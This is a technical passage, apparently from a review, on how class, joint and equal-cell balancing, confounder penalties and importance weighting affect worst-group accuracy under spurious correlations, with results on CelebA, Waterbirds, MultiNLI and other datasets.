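The MultiNLI results help show how noisy these figures are, because the dataset's classes were balanced from the start. Class subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, yet it scored 2.7 points below plain training. Balancing can't explain that difference, so it must come mostly from the random search and variation between runs. Differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table could also be noise.

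Equal-cell balancing did not help much on MultiNLI either, while group DRO gained about ten points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation words are too rare to dominate training, so completely removing the association brings little benefit and wastes much of the data.

On the other datasets, class reweighting helped more when the rarest class was rarer. It improved accuracy by 6.2 points on CivilComments, where 11% of comments are toxic, by 3.2 points on CelebA, where 15% of people are blond, and by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, where 23% of birds are waterbirds. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if class balancing helps by correcting for a rare class.

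The gain on CivilComments also depended on careful tuning. Among the five best hyperparameter settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% for class reweighting, compared with 71.4% to 72.0% for equal-cell reweighting.

Equal-cell reweighting beat class reweighting by 4.5 points on CivilComments but by only 1.4 to 1.6 points on the other three datasets, which is within the noise. The subsampling results give a clearer comparison. The next table also shows how many training examples each scheme keeps, calculated from the cell counts.

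| | Class subsampling: examples | Class subsampling: worst-group accuracy | Equal-cell subsampling: examples | Equal-cell subsampling: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 48,534 | 79.9% | 5,548 | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 2,226 | 82.4% | 224 | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 205,866 | 64.9% | 9,126 | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 61,030 | 51.2% | 50,924 | 71.8% |

Equal-cell subsampling did better on every dataset, despite using less data. On Waterbirds, training on 224 images without the association gave better results than training on 2,226 images with it. Such a small training set was probably enough because the networks had already learned general visual features from other photographs.

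Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling. One reason they suggest for its poor results is that random selection could easily miss the few examples in the worst cell. The cell counts don't support this explanation, because in CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments the smallest cell belongs to the rarest class, which class subsampling keeps whole. Class subsampling does shrink the small cells of the common class. In Waterbirds, for example, it keeps about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. But that doesn't explain the result on CivilComments, where class reweighting, which is meant to produce the same mixture, scored 16 points higher.

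(The Waterbirds counts in the paper by Idrissi and colleagues appear under swapped names. Their table lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. In the counts by LaBonte and colleagues given earlier, these are landbirds on land and waterbirds on land. The mistake does not affect the accuracies.)

### Why class balancing can help

Class balancing lowers the threshold for predicting the rare class. In CelebA, that class includes blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy, so the lower threshold improves accuracy for them.

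A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that gender is plainly visible and that the hair gives a score with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The score averages 3 for blond people and 0 for everyone else. With CelebA's cell counts, the Bayes predictor calls a woman blond if her score exceeds 1.88 and a man blond if his exceeds 2.79. The distance between the two cutoffs is

log ω / 3 = log 15.4 / 3 = 0.91

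Class balancing lowers both genders' cutoffs by (log 5.7) / 3 = 0.58, to 1.30 and 2.21, so the gap between them does not change. Both genders have the same cutoff under joint balancing (2.08) and under equal-cell balancing (1.5).

The table shows the accuracy in each cell. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest overall error that a correlation shift could produce when 14.9% of people are blond.

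| Training data | Blond women | Blond men | Women who are not blond | Men who are not blond | Range of overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced or group-balanced | 86.9% | 58.2% | 97.0% | 99.7% | 6.6 points |
| Class-balanced | 95.5% | 78.5% | 90.3% | 98.6% | 9.6 points |
| Jointly balanced | 82.1% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 0 |
| Equal-cell | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 |

Class balancing raises worst-group accuracy from 58.2% to 78.5%, but it makes the overall error more sensitive to correlation shift. The accuracy gap between blond women and blond men narrows, while the gap between women and men who are not blond widens from 2.7 to 8.3 points. The second gap affects overall error more because 85% of people are not blond. If the classes were equally common in use, the range of overall error under correlation shift would shrink from 15.7 to 12.7 points, but the classifier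 still would not be invariant.

Joint balancing makes the model invariant, but its worst-group accuracy is less than four points higher than class balancing's. Equal-cell balancing reaches 93.3% because it both removes the association and corrects for the rare class. Either change alone improves worst-group accuracy a good deal, so a method can score well without removing the association.

Hill and colleagues describe class balancing as an implicit, partial form of cell balancing. Class balancing does partly balance the total weights of the cells, but it does not balance the mix of cells within a class, which their experiment varied.

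The same threshold shift can do harm when the worst cell belongs to the common class. In the worked example with webbed feet, class balancing reduced accuracy on landbirds on water from 80% to zero. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) calls class balancing surprisingly powerful for improving worst-group accuracy, but reports that subsampling, resampling and loss weights behave differently. According to Hill and colleagues, each method can substantially reduce worst-group accuracy on some of these datasets.

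### How researchers choose the final model

All of Idrissi and colleagues' results depend on validation data with confounder labels, even for methods that train without them. The researchers repeated model selection using average validation accuracy, which does not require these labels.

| Average worst-group accuracy (%) | Selected with confounder labels | Selected without them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.5 | 57.9 |
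| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Equal-cell reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Equal-cell subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Removing the labels lowers plain training's accuracy by 15.6 points, far more than the 2.7 points that class reweighting adds. This probably also explains much of the difference from the results of Sagawa and colleagues. Plain training on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% in their study and 79.7% here, where the search selected settings that did well in the worst cell. The claim that class reweighting needs no confounder labels is therefore true only of training. For a team with no such labels at all, class balancing still raises accuracy from 57.9% to 63.1%, but both figures are well below the published ones.

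The choice between one variable and two also arises in validation. Alloula and colleagues trained models with Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. They selected the final model by its performance on different subgroups of the validation data. The next table gives the AUC on test data without the association. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It does not depend on the threshold, so a model can't improve it merely by predicting the rare class more often.

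| | MNIST | Chest X-rays | CelebA | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| Selected by label alone | 0.890 | 0.734 | 0.947 | 0.776 |
| Selected by confounder alone | 0.890 | 0.695 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| Selected by cell | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.831 |

On the X-rays and the comments, selecting by a single variable gave a model that scored worse on average than plain training, while selecting by cell gave a better model. On CelebA, the choice made no real difference. Some of the good results may be due to chance. On the X-rays, selecting by the patient's sex, which was not the confounder, also gave 0.791, and on MNIST, random subgroups did as well as cells.

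Selecting by cell requires enough validation examples in every cell, and many applications do not have them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods on small image datasets in which the association was extremely strong in both the training and the validation data. They found that the rare cells contained too few validation examples for reliable tuning. If a cell has ten examples and the model's true accuracy there is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 points. The average difference between plain training and equal-cell reweighting in the study by Idrissi and colleagues was 4.9 points, so validation with so few examples could easily lead to choosing the wrong method.

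Delzer and Bender also found that group DRO and retraining the last layer on equal cells generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the network's decisions to find and correct its reliance on the confounder. The most consistent of these methods adds altered copies of the training images to break the association between class and confounder, which supplies examples that reweighting a nearly empty cell cannot.

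## When joint balancing is not enough

The proof that joint balancing works assumes that the label produces the core features, that there is only one confounder, and that no feature depends on both label and confounder. Schrouff and colleagues broke these assumptions one at a time. They broke the first with Amazon reviews, where the features produce the label, and the other two with altered versions of their coloured digits. The last three rows of the table come from test data without the association.

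| | Reviews, class-balanced | Reviews, jointly balanced | Digits, second confounder | Digits, mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's own training distribution | 65.8% | 57.4% | 76.9% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy without the association | 55.8% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 9.2% | 39.9% | 55.5% | 0.0% |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.554 |

Both digit networks trained on jointly balanced data. Joint balancing gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on the basic version of the digits, which satisfies all the assumptions.

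### Tasks in which the features produce the label

Readers decide whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text influences the label. The graph is now:

- core features → label Y ← hidden cause U
- hidden cause U → confounder Z → confounder features

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use this task with the review's sentiment as Z. They suggest that product type could be the hidden cause, for instance if books get more positive reviews and book buyers are also quicker to vote a review helpful.

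In this graph, the core features C are independent of Z in the data as a whole, but not within a class. A helpful review that is not about a book probably earned its votes by being detailed. Joint balancing keeps these within-class differences and changes how the classes combine. Before and after balancing, the distribution of the core features for a given z is

P(C|z) = Σ_y P(C|y,z) P(y|z)

Q(C|z) = Σ_y P(C|y,z) P(y)

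In the first sum, the weights P(y|z) exactly offset the differences within the classes, so the result doesn't depend on z. Replacing those weights with P(y), as in the second sum, generally makes the result depend on z.

Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. Every book review is positive and every other review is negative. A review has a 10% chance of being helpful, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and another 40 if it is about a book. Helpful positive reviews make up 35% of the data and helpful negative ones 15%, so the odds ratio between helpfulness and sentiment is 5.4. The table gives the best predictor's probability that a review is helpful.

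| | Original data | Jointly balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, positive | 90% | 79% |
| Detailed, negative | 50% | 70% |
| Brief, positive | 50% | 30% |
| Brief, negative | 10% | 21% |

Joint balancing greatly reduces the influence of sentiment but does not remove it. Among equally detailed reviews, positive sentiment originally multiplies the odds by 9. The joint weights divide this factor by 5.4, the odds ratio in the data as a whole, which leaves 1.65. Under the basic anti-causal graph, the two odds ratios are equal and the influence disappears. Balancing also creates a new association between sentiment and detail. Half of the negative reviews and half of the positive ones were detailed before balancing, compared with 60% and 40% after.

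The usual test for invariance is misleading here because a predictor can fail it even while ignoring sentiment. A predictor that labels a review helpful exactly when it is detailed misses 36% of the helpful positive reviews and 17% of the helpful negative ones, so it fails both equalized odds and the cell-risk test. A more suitable test changes how strongly product type influences sentiment and keeps everything else fixed. The relationship between detail and helpfulness then stays the same, and the predictor's error remains 30%.

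Schrouff and colleagues randomly generated a hidden variable and used it to flip some helpfulness labels and to influence which of two meaningless suffixes they attached to common words such as "the" and "my". Compared with class balancing, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% and cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.542 to 0.060. But the jointly balanced model was only 57.4% accurate on its own training distribution, against 65.8% for the class-balanced model.

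Schrouff and colleagues take this drop as a sign that joint balancing may not give the best invariant predictor in a causal task. The drop is weak evidence for this, because the class-balanced model could exploit the suffixes on its own training distribution. Joint balancing also caused a similar drop on the basic digits, where it is optimal in theory. On reviews without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate.

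Joint balancing works in a causal task if the association comes only from selection. For example, a website might delete most unhelpful negative reviews when sentiment was originally unrelated to detail or helpfulness. Deletion depends only on a review's cell, so it doesn't change how detailed the reviews within each cell are. Joint weights remove the association that deletion created, and the earlier proof applies.

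### A second confounder

For the second failure, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the left or right of each digit image. The cross was on one side for 20% of the low digits and 90% of the high ones. They then balanced the label jointly with the colour of the noise, but not with the position of the cross.

Write V for the position of the cross. If V and the colour are unrelated within each class, the joint weights for colour don't change P(V|Y), and the log-odds still contain the term

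log [P(V|1)/P(V|0)]

Moving the cross from one side to the other therefore multiplies the predicted odds by 36, even if the colours are carefully balanced. In the experiment, balancing also left a weak correlation between V and the colour (−0.16, compared with −0.60 before), so the cross still gave some information about the colour.

Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7% when neither the cross nor the colour was associated with the label, and worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. The network was far from the best possible predictor, since the cross alone identifies the class 85% of the time in the original data. The experiment therefore confirms that a second confounder does harm, but gives a poor estimate of how much.

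Photographs contain many such factors, most of them unlabelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied two image collections, COCO, labelled by object, and imSitu, labelled by action. The researchers discarded images until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women. They then measured how accurately a second network could infer the person's gender, first from the true labels and then from the classifier's outputs. For a comparison at equal accuracy, they added random errors to the true labels until these were only as accurate as the classifier. "Amplification" is how much more accurately the network infers gender from the outputs than from these altered labels.

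| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender inferred from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender inferred from outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

After balancing, the true labels were weak predictors of gender, but the amplification was as large as before. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features are the cause. For example, children might appear in many cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men. A classifier that treats children as a sign of cooking would then predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data.

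They did not test this explanation directly, and their measure may overstate the problem. The second network received the classifier's numerical scores but only yes-or-no true labels, and scores can carry more information. A classifier whose scores reveal gender also does not necessarily make more errors for one gender.

An engineer who has labelled both confounders can balance the class label against their combinations by weighting each example by P(y)P(z,v)/P(y,z,v). This quickly becomes impractical as confounders are added, because ten yes-or-no confounders and two classes give 2,048 cells, many of them probably empty. Balancing the label against each confounder separately is easier but can miss associations with their combinations. For example, if Z and V are independent fair coin flips and Y is 1 exactly when they differ, Y is independent of each one but completely determined by the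 two together.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried the pairwise approach. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, each on a billion image-text pairs. In one dataset they made men and women equally frequent and removed correlations between gender and occupation. In another they also removed correlations between gender and a list of related items, such as computers and briefcases. They reasoned that a model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

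Balancing reduced the difference in how strongly the model associated occupations with men and with women. Balancing the related items as well made this difference larger again, though it helped reduce the model's general tendency to favour one gender in unrelated images. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra constraints conflicted with the original ones when the algorithm could not satisfy them all. They conclude that balancing helps with bias but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in later use.

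### Features that mix label and confounder

Joint balancing also fails when a single feature depends on both label and confounder. An animal's fur, for instance, may vary with both its species and its habitat. Schrouff and colleagues give a simple example in which Y and Z are independent fair coin flips and the only feature is

X = Y OR Z

X is 0 when Y and Z are both 0, and 1 otherwise. The data is already jointly balanced, so all four combinations of Y and Z are equally common. Two of the three combinations with X = 1 have Y = 1, so the best predictor gives class 1 a probability of 2/3 when X = 1 and zero when X = 0. It predicts class 1 whenever X = 1, so it misclassifies every example with Y = 0 and Z = 1, and no others. Its error rate is the share of the data with that combination, which a correlation shift can move anywhere between 0 and 50%.

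Y and Z can be independent overall but become dependent once we know X. For example, when X = 1, Y must be 1 if Z = 0, but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if Z = 1.

To test this on digits, Schrouff and colleagues coloured the noise blue if either Y or Z was 1, and red otherwise. The network reached 90.3% accuracy on this distribution, but when colour depended on Z alone, its accuracy in the worst cell was 0.0%. This makes sense because every training image with red noise showed a low digit, while half of the high digits in the test had red noise. A network that called every red image a low digit and read the blue ones correctly about 87% of the time would score 90% in training and 68% in the test, close to the reported figures.

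This test is harsher than a correlation shift because it changes what the images in a cell look like. If the colour had still followed Y OR Z, the network could have read most of the blue digits, and its accuracy would have varied much less. The zero therefore reflects a failure under a kind of change that joint balancing does not address.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* studies mixed features with continuous variables. The label is a number y with variance 1, and the input consists of

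x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 1.5

x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.5

Adding x₁ and x₂ cancels z, so a predictor that weights them equally does not depend on z. However, even when y and z are independent, the best predictor gives x₂ more weight because it is less noisy. If z has variance 0.5, the best weights are in the ratio 3 to 5. Since 3x₁ + 5x₂ contains 8y + 2z, the prediction rises with z.

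The relationship between a mixed feature and the label can even reverse. If z averages −2y, then x₂ averages −y, so a predictor that learned to treat large values of x₂ as evidence for large y would be wrong. (The paper gives this reversal as an example for x₁, but the signs only work for x₂.)

### Balancing does not delete an arrow from the graph

In the basic anti-causal graph, joint balancing has the effect of deleting the link between label and confounder and leaving everything else unchanged. Schrouff and colleagues state in Proposition 5.1 that this isn't true in general, because the balanced distribution need not have the independences that the graph without that link implies.

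In the invented reviews, for example, deleting the hidden cause's influence on sentiment would leave detail and sentiment independent, but balancing made negative reviews more likely to be detailed. Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with a similar graph. After balancing, the label and the confounder were not significantly associated (p = 0.34), but the confounder was clearly associated with a feature that had been independent of it (p < 0.0001).

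Balancing can also make a harmless confounder informative. Suppose that enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, and readers find long reviews helpful:

- sentiment Z → length → helpfulness Y

Suppose 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones are long. Suppose also that 80% of long reviews and 20% of short ones are helpful, regardless of sentiment. After sentiment and helpfulness are jointly balanced, a long review has a 65% chance of being helpful if it is positive and an 89% chance if it is negative. The best predictor of helpfulness on the balanced data therefore uses sentiment, whereas length alone was enough before balancing.

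When balancing is not enough, engineers often add a second remedy, and they may choose it by looking at the graph with the link deleted. This is unreliable because, by Proposition 5.1, the balanced data may not follow that graph.

### Penalising dependence on the confounder

A common second remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows when the model's outputs depend on the confounder. Many researchers measure this dependence by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions P₀ and P₁, it is

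MMD(P₀,P₁) = sup_ω [E₀ ω − E₁ ω]

Here ω is any function from a chosen set, and E₀ and E₁ are averages under the two distributions. The MMD is the largest difference between these two averages for any function in the set. If the set is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. It can therefore detect the dependence in the earlier example, where a model's outputs for waterbirds averaged 0.8 on both backgrounds but varied only on land. The average squared output in that example is 0.64 on water and 0.68 on land.

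In practice, a program computes a measure of similarity for pairs of outputs. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between groups. Makar and colleagues add it to a weighted loss and minimise

Σ w(y,z) × loss + α × MMD²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They apply the penalty to the features inside the network, using the same joint weights.

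An engineer must also choose whether to require outputs to be independent of Z overall (demographic parity) or within each class (separation). Veitch and colleagues derive the appropriate choice from the causal graph. They show which independence a predictor must satisfy if changing Z alone would not change its output. The table combines their result with the effect of joint balancing.

| Setting | Independence to require in the original data | Joint balancing |
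|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, one confounder | Within classes | Sufficient alone, and compatible with the penalty |
| Anti-causal, mixed features | Within classes | Insufficient alone, but compatible with the penalty |
| Causal, with a hidden common cause | Overall | Interferes with the penalty |
| Causal, association from selection only | Within classes | Sufficient alone if no features are mixed |
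| Anti-causal, second confounder ignored | Neither is enough | Insufficient, and the penalty can make things worse |

On the original CelebA data, requiring overall independence would force even a perfect hair-colour classifier to make mistakes, because more women than men are blond. Joint balancing removes this conflict between independence and accuracy. Makar and colleagues can require overall independence in an anti-causal task only because they also use the balancing weights.

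Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews without joint weights. In one anti-causal task, the label was the review's score, and the confounder was a set of meaningless suffixes attached to common words. They switched the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. The within-class penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. In another anti-causal task, where the label was the product category and the confounder was sentiment, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no penalty.

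On MNLI, the within-class penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty did not. When the within-class penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair of sentences and worst-group accuracy fell to zero, so a low MMD alone does not show that the penalty worked.

Satisfying the requirement doesn't guarantee invariance for each example either. Two groups can receive the same distribution of outputs even if changing Z would change the output for particular reviews. Veitch and colleagues need further assumptions in causal tasks. For example, if the hidden cause changes how the core features affect the label, that effect may differ between training and use, and training data alone isn't enough to learn the new effect.

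A penalty can also destroy useful information. Suppose half of the backgrounds are foggy, and fog has nothing to do with the type of bird. The bird's shape identifies the class 90% of the time in clear pictures and 50% of the time in fog, so a predictor that uses the shape is right 70% of the time overall. In fog, its outputs must have the same distribution for both classes, because nothing in the picture distinguishes the classes. If the outputs must also be independent of fog within each class, they must have that same distribution in clear pictures too, so the predictor can be right at most 50% of the time.

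*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* proves a result of this kind and proposes a weaker requirement. On jointly balanced data, the confounder should give no further information about the label once the model's features are known. The model may then use the fog to adjust how much weight it gives the shape, but its error will still be higher in fog, so it is not risk-invariant.

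### When weights and penalties work together

Makar and colleagues tested combinations on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the confounder. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table shows the average AUC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training method | Sex and pneumonia independent | Same association as in training |
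|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Joint weights | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Joint weights and overall penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Overall penalty without weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Within-class penalty without weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |

The evidence for adding the penalty is stronger than the evidence for the weights. Adding the penalty raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75, a gain of about three standard errors. The weights alone raised it from 0.62 to 0.69, but ordinary training varied so much between runs that this gain is only about one standard error. Ordinary training also did much worse than weighted training on data with the same mixture as its training set, where in theory it should have had the advantage. This suggests that the unweighted networks trained poorly for reasons other than using sex as a shortcut.

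In theory, the within-class penalty needs no weights in this task. Makar and colleagues suspect that this penalty did worse because networks train on small batches of images, and it must compare men and women separately in each class. Only about 2.5% of the training images show women without pneumonia, so a batch of 64 would contain fewer than two on average. The overall penalty compares all the women with all the men, so it has more images in each comparison.

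The penalty also reduces the range of predictors that fit a limited sample, so it can help even when there is no association to remove. Makar and colleagues found that the penalty improved performance in a version of Waterbirds where bird and background were already independent.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* proposes nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), which also combines joint weights with a penalty. The penalty measures how much information the confounder carries about the label and the network's features taken together. The researchers tested NuRD on pictures of birds, 90% of which had the bird's usual background in training but only 10% in the test. NuRD was right 83% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary training and 90% for a network trained on data with no association between bird type and background.

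NuRD raised accuracy from 37% to 61% on chest X-rays from two hospital datasets, where the association between dataset and pneumonia was reversed in the test set. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most of the problem remained. These comparisons do not separate the effect of NuRD's weights from that of its penalty.

Schrouff and colleagues added the within-class penalty when training on their jointly balanced digits. It made little difference on the basic version, as expected, since balancing had already succeeded there. With mixed features, moderate penalties greatly improved worst-group accuracy and brought training and test accuracy close together. With the second confounder, the penalised network's worst-group accuracy was at chance level, lower than with balancing alone. The researchers suggest that this network relied entirely on the green cross.

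Balancing and penalties interfered with each other on the helpfulness task, and the invented example shows why. A predictor that calls detailed reviews helpful selects half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones in the original data, so the overall penalty is zero. In the balanced data, it selects 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones, so the penalty pushes the model away from the feature it should use.

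The experimental results were consistent with this. On the original Amazon data, medium and strong penalties made accuracy nearly constant as the association changed. On the balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less constant, and the models were less accurate overall at similar penalty strengths. This comparison is better evidence than the drop from 65.8% to 57.4% that joint balancing is suboptimal for the task, because it tests both kinds of model on the same distributions. For a causal task with a hidden common cause, Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing first.

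### Diagnosing a failure on CelebA

Real datasets do not come with a causal graph, so Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer what was wrong on CelebA by applying different remedies and comparing the results. They trained networks to recognise blond hair, with 4,096 portraits in the balanced training set, and tested every network on 400 jointly balanced portraits.

| | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
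|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Jointly balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Jointly balanced data, pre-trained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with within-class penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Joint balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy, but accuracy in the worst cell was still far below average. The researchers assumed that the task is anti-causal and considered three explanations: poor internal features, mixed features, and a second confounder.

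They first used a network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose to 72.6%, but the equalized-odds gap hardly changed, so they looked for another cause. They then trained on the original data with the within-class penalty, which should have helped if mixed features were the problem. Worst-group accuracy instead fell to 14.6%, and they inferred that a second confounder was probably responsible. They found no other labelled attribute with a strong enough association to explain the result, and suggested that several small associations or an unlabelled attribute might explain it.

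A simpler explanation for the last result is that the network gives almost every portrait the same output, as happened on MNLI when the penalty was too strong. That would produce an equalized-odds gap close to zero, like the reported 0.001. If the network nearly always predicts "not blond", it would also have very low accuracy on blond people and fairly high accuracy overall, provided that most of the test portraits show people who are not blond. The reported figures are only possible with unequal cells in any case, because with four cells of equal size, a worst-group accuracy of 14.6% would limit overall accuracy to 78.7%.

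The gap that remains after balancing may also come more from training than from the causal graph. Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on CelebA with 5,548 portraits split equally among the combinations of class and confounder. They used a pre-trained network and chose the settings using validation data with confounder labels. Photographs of celebrities could plausibly contain a second confounder, but that does not show that one caused the gap.

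## How reweighting and subsampling behave in trained networks

Engineers can balance a dataset in three ways. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor, resampling draws rare examples more often, and subsampling discards common ones. With unlimited data, all three lead to the same best predictor. With finite data, the choice of method can make a large difference to the trained network. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, class reweighting beat class subsampling by 16 points on CivilComments.

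### The same mixture from different data

Let q(y,z) be the share that a cell should have after balancing, and r(y,z) the expected loss in that cell. All three methods aim to minimise

Σ q(y,z) r(y,z)

Loss weights and resampling also give the same average gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. Subsampling gives that gradient only as an average over all the subsets that someone might have drawn, and a network trains on just one of them. (What Idrissi and colleagues call reweighting is resampling in this terminology.)

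The table compares the methods on CelebA. The last column gives the training weight or sampling frequency of a portrait of a blond man relative to one of a non-blond woman.

| Scheme | Odds ratio | Different portraits of blond men | Different portraits of people who are not blond | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights or resampling | 15.4 | 1,387 | 138,503 | 5.7 |
| Class subsampling | 15.4 | 1,387 | 24,267 | 1 |
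| Equal-cell weights or resampling | 1 | 1,387 | 138,503 | 52 |
| Equal-cell subsampling | 1 | 1,387 | 2,774 | 1 |

The first two schemes produce the same mixture of cells, and so do the last two. Within each pair, the schemes differ in how many distinct portraits they use and how heavily training relies on each one.

### Why loss weights lose influence

A flexible enough network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, which also brings the weighted sum of the losses close to zero for any positive example weights. Many networks fit the data this well, and the example weights no longer determine which of them is best, so the result depends on how training proceeds.

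For a linear classifier, we can see what happens to the weights. Let m be an example's margin, which is its score with the sign chosen so that a positive value means a correct prediction. The usual classification losses behave like e^(−m) when m is large. A weight w changes this to

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

Weighting an example by w has the same effect as subtracting log w from its margin. Equal-cell balancing gives each blond man a weight of 29.3, which subtracts 3.4 from the margin. That matters when typical margins are around 1, but makes little difference when they are in the hundreds. If the classifier can separate the classes perfectly, training keeps increasing the margins, so the weights matter less and less.

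In the limit, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible for parameters of a given size. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights do not affect this limit. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and copies do not change the smallest margin. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves the result for weighted losses and extends it to some nonlinear networks.

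In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, using class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the researchers found no clear relationship between the weights and the number of images labelled as dogs.

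For an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first uses majority votes of nine networks, which removes much of the random variation. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples from one class, however, the networks' predictions shifted towards the other class, and reweighting to compensate did not reverse the shift.

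The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Engineers usually train the language model BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The L2 result fits the formula above, because the penalty limits the margins and so keeps log w from becoming negligible.

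Another option is to change the loss, and Wang and colleagues use one that decreases like 1/m^α for large margins m. Weighting an example by w then has the same effect as dividing its margin by w^(1/α), a proportional change that does not fade as margins grow. In tests on imbalanced photographs and CelebA, the new loss with weights beat the usual weighted loss by up to nine percentage points. The best weights differed from the standard ones. With α = 1 and one class ten times as common as the other, the rare class should, according to their theory, get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

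Training usually stops well before reaching the max-margin limit. Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer of trained networks for ten times the usual number of steps, and it still had not converged to the max-margin solution. The smallest margin in a cell also predicted that cell's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The theory explains why weights lose influence, but it does not predict how accurate a particular network will be in each cell.

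### Larger models and memorised examples

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports that, with equal-cell weights on CelebA, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% in its worst cell. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. With equal-cell subsampling, larger networks did better in the worst cell too. One of them had a worst-cell error of 15.1%, with about the same average error as the smallest weighted network.

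The proposed explanation is that training favours models that memorise fewer examples. Suppose 300 of 3,000 bird pictures have an unusual background, and the core features point to the wrong class in 20% of the 3,000. A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 300 unusual pictures from incidental details, while one that relies on the core features has to memorise 600, so training favours the model that relies on the background.

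Reweighting does not change these numbers, because the model has to memorise each picture only once, whatever its weight. If we instead subsample to 300 usual and 300 unusual pictures, a model that relies on the core features has to memorise 120 pictures, while one that relies on the background still has to memorise 300. In the researchers' simulations, larger models no longer did worse in the worst cell when the cells were equal in size, or when the confounder features were less informative.

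*The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports, however, that larger pre-trained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy with a suitable form of class balancing. The networks had between 3.4 million and about 100 million parameters, and those that fit all the training data showed gains of up to 12 points with size. Pre-training probably made the core features easier to use, so the networks had less to memorise.

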